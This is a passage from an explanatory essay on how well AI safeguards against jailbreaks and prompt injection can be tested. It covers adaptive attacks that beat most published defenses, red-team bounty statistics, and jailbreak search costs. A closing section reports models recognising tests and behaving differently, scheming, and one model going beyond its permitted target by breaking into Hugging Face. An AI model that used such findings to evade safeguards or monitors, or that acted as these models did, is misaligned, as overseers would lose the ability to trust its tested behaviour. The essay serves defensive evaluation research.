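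*L*(*T*) − *L*(*S*) ≤ *c* × *V*(*T*).

The constant *c* reflects how sharply the model's answers change with its features, and how sharply the loss changes with the answers. If an adversary can't change those features much, new attacks can't do much more damage than old ones.

A developer who doesn't know *T* can't measure *V*(*T*), so Dai and colleagues add an assumption. They suppose that some increasing function *s*, with *s*(0) = 0, links the two variations, so that *V*(*T*) ≤ *s*(*V*(*S*)) for every model the training could produce. The bound then becomes

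*L*(*T*) − *L*(*S*) ≤ *c* × *s*(*V*(*S*)).

The developer still can't calculate the right-hand side, because *s* depends on the unknown attacks. But lowering *V*(*S*), the variation under known attacks, is now certain to lower that side. If *s* triples its input, for example, halving *V*(*S*) halves the most that the new attacks can add.

The bound applies only if such a function exists. If the developer trains on no attacks, *V*(*S*) is zero for every model while *V*(*T*) can be large, so no function can link them. The same problem should arise whenever a new attack exploits something that the training attacks did not. Dai and colleagues proved that the function exists for simple linear models and some kinds of pixel change, but they don't know whether it exists for neural networks in general. They also warn that the bound can be loose.

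Penalizing variation during training helped a little. In one experiment on small pictures, it raised accuracy against the whole range of attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten percentage points. The bound is probably less useful for language models, because an attacker who can type anything has an enormous *T*, so *V*(*T*) is likely to be about as large as the model allows.

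### Held-out attacks on language models

Without such a guarantee, researchers have to measure how well a safeguard works. Akhi built 5,441 artificial prompts in 16 categories and first tested the detector in the usual way, on a random tenth of the training pool. It scored 100%, but 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a prompt it had trained on. Akhi then kept three classes out of training: disguised text, instructions split into parts, and languages other than English. Accuracy fell to 75.5%. A detector that called everything an attack would have scored 66%.

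The detector still caught 88% of the split instructions, so some protection carried over. Neither more training data from the familiar classes nor a larger model improved the overall result, but adding those 24 examples from the two main withheld classes raised accuracy on the remaining prompts from 67% to 96.5%. However, it also made the detector more likely to flag disguised text in general, and accuracy on harmless prompts in unfamiliar disguises dropped from 92% to 9%.

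Fomin withheld whole datasets instead of classes, using 18 datasets with a total of about 105,000 prompts. Some contained only attacks and others only harmless text, such as office emails, so a classifier could do well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. In ordinary tests, one classifier ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. On datasets withheld from its training, the figure fell to 91.2%, so its ranking errors rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. An unfamiliar dataset may contain familiar kinds of attack, so even modest novelty can multiply a classifier's errors.

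Newly written prompts can cause a larger drop. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten public classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The classifier with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that its makers had trained it on some of the public prompts. The new prompts may also be harder, since about half presented a harmful request as research or business.

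Young recommends judging classifiers mainly by how well they generalize, and one of IBM's classifiers lost only 6.5 points. A small drop alone doesn't make a classifier good, because a poor one has fewer points to lose. The IBM model sometimes produced harmful content instead of judging the request.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that prompt injection attacks missed by two widely used detectors worked about as often as those the detectors caught. About 41% of all the attacks took control of the larger target model. The rate was 39% to 44% for missed attacks and 37% to 46% for caught ones.

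Some safeguards work well against kinds of attack they were not trained on. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that rejected 96.4% of attacks on average after training on plainly worded harmful requests and no jailbreaks. Adding two kinds of jailbreak to the training made almost no difference. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector of attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions. The researchers withheld each of four families of attack from training in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks with no false alarms.

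These results may be so good because the withheld attacks had something in common with the training examples. All four families of leakage attack have the same goal, and a jailbreak usually still contains a harmful request. A detector that responds to the adversary's goal is more likely to catch a new method than one that responds to the wording of earlier attacks.

Testers can only withhold a class of attack they already know about. A held-out test therefore estimates how well a safeguard would handle attacks about as unfamiliar as the ones the tester chose, but a real first encounter may involve something much stranger. For this reason, failing the test is more informative than passing it. If a detector misses four-fifths of a class that researchers already know about, they have little reason to trust it against a class nobody has imagined.

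For Akhi's detector, the 18% matters more than the 75.5%, because an adversary will use whichever class works. Testers can reduce their own influence by inventing attacks for the test, as Kang and colleagues did, or by using dated attacks, as Piet and colleagues did, so that other people determine which attacks come later. But dated collections contain only attacks that somebody shared, which careful criminals have no reason to do.

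### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Testing a safeguard on held-out attacks does not imitate an adversary who studies the safeguard. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote rules for testing against such an adversary in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, after other researchers had quickly found flaws in most published defenses for image recognition.

The people who build a defense should first state its threat model, and anyone who claims to have broken the defense must stay within that model. The builders should assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Cryptographers have followed this principle since the nineteenth century, keeping secret only what they can easily replace, such as a key. The builders should then try as hard as they can to break their own defense.

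Running a standard set of attacks is not enough to test a new defense, because people tuned those attacks to earlier defenses. Many attacks on image models work by measuring how a small change to a picture would affect the model's answer. Some defenses only make that measurement unreliable, so the attack fails even though an altered picture that fools the model still exists and a different attack can find it.

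Carlini and colleagues suggest checks for such mistakes. The test is probably flawed if giving the attacker more freedom doesn't raise the attack's success rate, or if an attacker with no limits still can't reach 100%. They also warn that a useless defense could satisfy every item on their checklist.

Some researchers want testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary, partly because random testing is poor at finding rare faults. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of triggering a failure.

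Six years later, in work presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Nasr and colleagues found that language model researchers had mostly stopped testing this way. Many reused fixed lists of old jailbreaks or ran standard attack programs with small budgets. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 defenses of four types: some added reminders to the model's instructions, some trained the model on examples of attacks, some filtered its inputs or outputs, and some relied on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly didn't know about.

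Their automated attackers all repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the promising ones. One was a language model that learned from rewards, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each example. Another searched by revising its best attempts and could query the target up to 800 times. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They checked the successful attacks by hand because an automated attacker sometimes learned to earn a high score without the attack working.

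The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defenses, but the team beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Against a model trained on examples of prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Fine-tuning can undo circuit breaking in an open model, but the team defeated it on every harmful request in the test without changing the model's weights.

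The table gives results for two of the models the team tested, both from 2025, working as agents on office tasks. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (reminder) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
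| Prompt Sandwiching (reminder) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Testing with only the fixed attack would have revealed no weakness in GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense. PIGuard resisted the search better than most defenses, but Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it.

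### How strong the attacker has to be

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. Nasr and colleagues write that the best a defense can do is make a determined tester "fail to prove that the defense is broken". On 29 tasks attempted by both people and the automated search, the search succeeded on 69%, while at least one person succeeded on every task. This comparison favors the people, since many of them tried each task and the search had one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

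*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) is a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which language models attack other language models. The attacking model saw the target's responses and could adapt, while the target treated each round as a new conversation. The attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first turn and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. Different attackers also find different weaknesses. Pooling the results of three attacking models turned up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone.

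Part of that rise may come from repetition rather than adaptation. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent try would succeed at least once in 15 tries about 14% of the time, without learning anything. Comparing these results with 15 attempts that ignore the target's responses would separate the two effects.

Models with similar overall scores could also differ widely in a single scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since overtaken, scored 8.3% and 11.1% overall, but in one scenario the attackers beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. With so few runs, the true figure for Opus could be anywhere from 36% to 80%, but that range doesn't overlap with GPT-5.4's.

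Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether each defense works rather than how hard it is to break. Developers may fairly object that no real criminal has unlimited time and computing power. The researchers accept that a defense can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with good encryption, but they don't think this describes a defense that someone can overcome with a day's use of ordinary rented hardware.

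Their own results are a better answer, because the attacks took so few queries that a criminal could run them. When the search succeeded, the typical number of queries before its first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defense.

The objection still has some merit. The search had access to a filter's confidence in its verdict, which many real attackers can't see. Nobody was watching for suspicious accounts either, whereas a company might ban a customer long before the hundredth attempt. In the competition, attacks on one version of Gemini succeeded in 11.1% of submissions with no defense and 0.4% with MELON, a defense that the search eventually beat. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful against unskilled or opportunistic attackers. An adaptive test can show that a safeguard is breakable, but a developer also needs to know how much time and money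 breaking it would take.

That cost may fall as AI agents begin to devise attack algorithms. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes a model that learned to look for new jailbreak strategies, starting from ideas in published research. The model's first version succeeded 73% of the time against one defended model. Developers, and anyone else who builds such a system, can use it to find attacks that weren't on the developers' list.

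## What surviving a red-team exercise proves

When a developer announces that a safeguard survived thousands of hours of red-teaming, it is offering evidence about how the safeguard will fare against future attacks. That evidence is stronger if a weak safeguard would probably have broken during the exercise, and if the red-teamers closely resemble the people who will attack it after release. The adversary here is a person misusing a model, or a program working for that person.

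### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails on each trial with the same unknown probability *p*, the trials are independent, and testers run *n* of them without a failure. The chance of that clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

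Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it applies to hours as well as to separate trials. If red-teamers attack a safeguard for 3,000 hours without breaking it, the upper limit is 3 breaks in 3,000 hours, or 1 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 100,000 hours of attack after release would produce 100 breaks. A popular model could easily be attacked for that long, since a thousand people each spending two hours a week would reach the total in about a year.

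The upper limit is the highest break rate that the test can't rule out. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a clean record is only weak evidence of that. If the true rate were one break per 30,000 hours, a 3,000-hour exercise would find nothing about 90% of the time, and 100,000 hours of real attacks would still produce about three breaks. The developer would need 300,000 hours of testing without a break to lower the upper limit to one break per 100,000 hours, which is about 150 people working full time for a year.

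The limit also applies only to the kind of failure the testers counted, so the search for universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 set no limit on narrower jailbreaks like Amazon's.

### Proving very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, about programs whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Such a program may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running at once.

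Butler and Finelli also considered a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of the program so that a fault in one does not matter. If three versions each failed once in a thousand hours, and failed independently, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But programmers working separately tend to make some of the same mistakes, and showing that the versions are independent at such low rates would take as much testing as the original problem did. A developer that stacks several AI safeguards and multiplies their miss rates is also assuming that they fail independently.

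The same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after watching a system run without failing. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with *t* clean hours behind it will survive another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

The system therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. After 3,000 hours without a failure, it has a 23% chance of surviving the next 10,000 hours and about a 3% chance of surviving the next 100,000.

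An observer can reasonably be more confident than the test alone justifies, but only for some other reason, such as a good understanding of why the design works. Anyone who ends up sure that a system will last far longer than it has been tested must have been nearly that sure before the test. Aircraft engineers often understand their designs this well, but classifier developers mostly don't, because they don't know in detail how a classifier produces its outputs.

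### When the trials are a search

Both calculations assume independent trials with a fixed chance of failure. That assumption is roughly true of an aircraft program's flights in ordinary weather, but not of people's attempts to find a jailbreak.

The measured failure rate depends on who chooses the attacks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's full report on its tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks by combining known techniques. A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 from the same set of techniques. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks (6%), compared with 385 of the expert's (77%). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). The expert's success rate was about 12 times the random rate against Grok and 26 times against Gemini. A rate that developers measure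 with one group of attackers therefore sets no limit on what a better group could achieve.

Attackers also repeat one another. If 200 people spend their first ten hours on the same well-known tricks, those 2,000 hours test the safeguard against only a few distinct ideas. Attackers learn as well, so the hundredth hour of an attack may be much more dangerous than the first. Once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, later attempts that use it succeed nearly every time, for anyone who has a copy, until the developer fixes the safeguard.

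Some differences favor the defender. Red-teamers usually work without fear of a ban, and their contract may tell them how the safeguard is built. A criminal attacking a hosted model has neither advantage, so 3/*n* is not a best case in every exercise. The safer claim is that the rule holds for more attacks of the kind already tried, by people of the same skill, under the same conditions.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

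Developers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the safeguard came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a request produces a given behavior its elicitation probability. Sampling one answer would show only whether the behavior occurred that time, but researchers can measure the probability itself even when it is tiny, often from the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word.

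Much of the danger comes from the few worst requests, so the team studied how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of requests, *n*. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and found that the top score rises almost linearly with log *n*. A developer can fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to estimate the top score for a much larger number of requests.

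Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces the behavior once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the trend is a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The worst of 10,000 requests would then produce the behavior about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen no failure, and so would have had no warning of these higher rates.

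To check the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each one. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they falsely reassure developers. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

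A factor of ten is a large error, but the developer would have learned even less from a test with no failures. A bigger weakness is that most of the forecasts concerned one fixed harmful sentence or a single keyword, because the researchers could calculate those probabilities with little compute. A model might be likely to produce the sentence and still be of little use to a criminal, or the reverse.

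A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), takes a similar approach, using 309 harmful requests worded 25 ways each, or 7,725 prompts. The researchers used a random 30% of the prompts to forecast how bad the worst of the remaining 70% would be, and the forecasts were reliable at several levels of harm. However, a random split would normally put some wordings of the same request on both sides, so the experiment tested the forecasts more on new wordings than on new requests.

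Jones and colleagues say that their method assumes the test requests and the later ones come from the same source, and that adversaries don't adapt. The method is well suited to predicting what will happen when a model that behaved well in a small trial starts answering billions of ordinary requests a day. It can also warn of people who keep trying old jailbreaks until one works. Its forecast would not cover a method of attack that nobody included in the test.

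### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's testing of its Constitutional Classifiers is the best-documented example of prolonged attack by humans. Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples that another model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first big test. The team chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 of those chosen took an active part. Over two months, they looked for a single method that would make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Using usage logs and surveys, the team estimated how many hours participants had spent. Its central estimate was 4,720, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so the published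 claim is the more cautious "over 3,000".

None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine answered more than six questions at that standard. Many of the best results came more from weaknesses in the automated grading than from classifier failures, so the scores may somewhat understate how well the classifiers worked.

Investigators traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic reasonably left this out of the classifiers' record, but a criminal could exploit a failure in any part of the system.

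The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic to Anthropic's chatbot. A safeguard that refused every request would survive any red-team exercise, so survival proves little unless the developer also reports how many harmless requests the safeguard blocks. Anthropic then developed a version that raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Automated tests measured a 4.4% attack success rate for that version, but the red-teamers had not attacked it.

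In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants succeeded on the sixth and seventh days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

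If the hours had been spread evenly over the week, the first five days would have included about 2,600 hours without a success. The rule of three would then have given an upper bound of about one expected success in the remaining 1,100 hours, but there were four. By then the participants had probably learned a good deal, and they had more reason to try because Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day.

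The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses as it found them.

The classifiers in the public demonstration may have been weaker than the prototype, but chance could also explain the difference in results. If people break a safeguard once every 4,000 hours on average, a 4,000-hour exercise will find no break 37% of the time.

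*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper on the next generation, gives enough detail to compare four designs. The "exchange" classifier reads a question and its answer together instead of judging each alone. The two-stage design saves money by sending only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. In the final design, the first stage examines the protected model's internal activity, which costs almost nothing. Anthropic's researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The upper limits in the last column are the equivalent of the rule of three for tests that did find failures.

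| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | 95% upper limit per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 30 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 28 |
| Two-stage design | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 18 |
| Final design | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 24 |

The final design has the lowest observed rate, and Anthropic calls it the most robust system it has tested. But the upper limit on its rate is higher than the two-stage design's, because red-teamers attacked it only about a third as often. If it were no better than the earliest classifiers, red-teamers would still have found at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak is even weaker evidence. Red-teamers found four against the earliest classifiers, and at that rate they would have found none in 198,000 attempts about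 a third of the time.

The final design is probably an improvement, since it also did well against a fixed collection of old jailbreaks. Its clearest advantage is its low overhead. Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computation a model needs, compared with almost 24% for the first generation, and it refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests during a month of monitoring. This makes it practical for a developer to leave it on for everybody.

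A footnote in the same paper shows how much the result of red-teaming depends on who is attacking. In 569,000 attempts, the paid red-teamers found no method that got the two-stage design to answer all eight questions in full. Experts outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks against it, with a lot of effort and some automated tools.

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues published a new class of automated attack that broke classifiers that had survived thousands of hours of human testing. The same testers could not have reliably estimated that risk by working longer, because none of them was using the new method.

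### How long an expert needs

The time experts take to break a safeguard is some evidence of its strength, even though counting hours without a failure is no use once it has failed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses this measure to compare the two models that Davies described. The first took ten minutes to break and the second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. A publicly known attack worked on the first model, but the team had to develop a new one for the second.

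The press release for the report, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That is a generous reading of two searches, because the time to a first success depends heavily on luck. If it varies as much as the waiting time between random events, the two results are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from almost nothing to more than a thousandfold. Experts' search times may well vary less, and the need for a new attack is itself a sign of real progress, but the 40-fold figure is still too uncertain to rely on heavily.

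Both tests also covered biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. The institute often found the same company's safeguards much easier to break on other subjects, and simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

More capable models don't necessarily resist attacks better. When the institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Resistance seemed to depend on how much work the company had put into its defenses. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model will hold out as long as the last one did, and has to test the new one too.

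More recent results are similar. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Six or seven hours is not long for a determined criminal, but these hours were worked by some of the best people in the field, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. That difference in skill offers less protection if experts share what they find, because a novice can use a jailbreak without being able to invent one. Hours of human effort will become a poorer measure of difficulty as programs do more of the searching. The Times watched four of the institute's experts use a custom program to attack a chatbot with thousands of automated prompts, and their working time alone would understate the effort because it leaves out the computing.

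### What it costs to find a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues measure difficulty in money. This can cover both people's time and computing, but their estimates count only the price of using the models. In July 2026 they tested leading models from four companies against combinations of 67 known techniques, most of them from published research, public code and online forums. The 360 harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks.

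Testing every combination on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per subject. It kept the combinations that worked on at least half and tested them on larger sets. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of all the requests in one subject.

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The same calculation gives $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A more careful estimate accounts for near-duplicate jailbreaks and includes the cost of confirming that each jailbreak is reliable. In the subjects where the search succeeded, this estimate is $102 to $206 per jailbreak for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Almost anyone could still afford these amounts, but they apply only to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software.

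For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood both the random search and the expert, the published cost of more than $14,200 comes from the rule of three. Since every combination failed, the team assumed the highest success rate consistent with that result and calculated what an attacker would spend at that rate. The team is 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists, would cost at least that much.

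The $15,000 figure depends on the size of the search and is little help in telling apart the models that passed. Grok and Gemini get the same figure for biology, where the random search also found nothing against them. The figure doesn't show that Fable 5 and Sol are equally strong, or that anyone with $15,000 could break them. Breaking them could cost much more, or much less for someone with a better method.

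The team's automated graders also missed about 24% of the successful attacks that human reviewers identified, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. A few near misses against the other two models could in principle have been successes. But the graders found so little against those models that this is unlikely to change the ranking.

FAR.AI used these tests to write a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must reliably resist the known techniques and any combination of them that an attacker could easily discover. The standard requires only defenses that other developers have described publicly and already use, so failing it is strong evidence of poor protection.

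Passing is much weaker evidence, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, of which the team tried 1,500. More importantly, the team left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. Timm and colleagues say adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, which are the ones that passed. Given Nasr and colleagues' success with adaptive attacks, a clean result against fixed attacks is no reason to expect a model to withstand a skilled adversary.

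A test based on known techniques also gets easier to pass as developers prepare for it. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they found, since companies often block the exact wording of a popular one. A developer could still train its classifiers on combinations of the 67 techniques and improve its score without getting better at stopping a new kind of attack. FAR.AI plans to add techniques over time, which will help as long as it adds them faster than developers can train for them.

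### A common standard

Anthropic reports vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the UK institute reports hours of expert work, and FAR.AI reports dollars. Nobody can convert one into another, so a government may be unable to tell from two companies' published results which has the better safeguards.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 proposal from the AI policy research organization GovAI, makes seven recommendations for fixing this. Developers would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each type of biological risk. They would also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, how easily people can get past them, and how well the model performs after a jailbreak. The last measure matters because some jailbreaks make a model much less competent. In Anthropic's tests, one attack cut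 Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, while another cut it only to 49%.

GovAI also wants a separate report for each major way of offering a model. A company may sell the same model to the public with strict classifiers and to selected businesses with looser ones, and testing one version gives little evidence about the other. The requirements would become stricter as models give more help with biology, and developers would have to explain how they reassess their safeguards when someone finds a new weakness. Vetted scientists would get broader access under closer supervision to protect legitimate research.

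These recommendations would make red-team results much easier to compare, but most current tests examine only the model and its classifiers, not the account checks and post-release monitoring that may be what stops a persistent attacker. GovAI sketches a broader framework that would combine all of these into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of adversary. That would be more useful than a single pass mark, because results can depend heavily on the attacker's skill. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2% of the random combinations produced a universal jailbreak, compared with almost half of the expert's.

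## Testing a system that may itself be the adversary

Unlike a classifier, an AI model might behave better because it is being tested. If a model has a goal its developer would forbid, and can detect that the developer is watching, it has a reason to behave well until the test ends. It may also behave well in real use because it can't yet misbehave without being caught or stopped. When the model itself may be the adversary, good behavior in either setting is weak evidence that it is safe.

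Bad behavior in a test is much stronger evidence about whether a model is trustworthy than good behavior is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is untrustworthy. A trustworthy model would pass a certain test 99% of the time, and an untrustworthy one would pass 95% of the time because it usually recognizes the test. If the model passes, the developer's estimate should fall only to about 9.6%. If it fails, the estimate should rise to about 36%. Repeating the test adds little if the model recognizes it for the same reason every time.

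### Trusting someone with a large sum

Yudkowsky's comparison with a thief who repays ten dollars but can't be trusted with a billion is right about incentives. Making more small loans doesn't help, because a thousand repaid loans put an upper limit on how often the borrower steals ten dollars, but not on how likely the borrower is to steal a billion.

In other ways a developer is better off than the lender. Current models, unlike the patient thief, often misbehave when little is at stake, so small tests catch some of them. A developer can also return copies of a model to the same moment hundreds of times, change one fact, and see whether the model's choice changes, whereas a lender sees each decision only once. Finally, the developer can stage an opportunity to do something terrible, which is like offering the thief a fake billion. This is a fair test of the model's motives if the model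 believes the opportunity is real.

Having trained the model helps the developer less than it might seem to, because training that rewards good behavior could produce either an honest model or one that is good at working out which of its actions are being checked.

### Telling a test from real use

Staged opportunities work poorly on a model that is good at telling a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into tests and real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 83%. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 50%. On transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks, the best score was 95%.

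Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether somebody would use the output or only grade it. The team chose the questions separately for each model because questions that worked well for one could work badly for another. Scores ranged from 76% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored higher than its predecessors. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, found that the ability to tell tests from real use also grows with a model's size.

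These scores measure what models can do when asked, and a model might never raise the question unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper bound, which assumes that the models answer honestly. Nobody has checked that assumption. The scores may also partly reflect writing style. Every model rated conversations written by Claude as more realistic than those written by other models, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations.

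However, models do bring up being tested without prompting. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model often understood the exact purpose of the test. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

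This has already left developers unable to rely on some of their tests. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or murder, because it didn't trust them to be "representative of behavior in the real extreme situations" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator later declined to give any verdict on the alignment of another leading model for much the same reason.

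### Whether awareness changes behavior

Recognizing a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and developers have published less about that. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Apollo Research, which ran its own tests on Astra, found more evaluation awareness than before. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

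Anthropic now looks for evaluation awareness in its models' internal activity as well as in their words. In its November audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with access to that activity looked for signs that the model had treated a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. It found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company doesn't say how the choices changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because the 43% could include both a model that words its answer a little more carefully and one that decides against sabotage.

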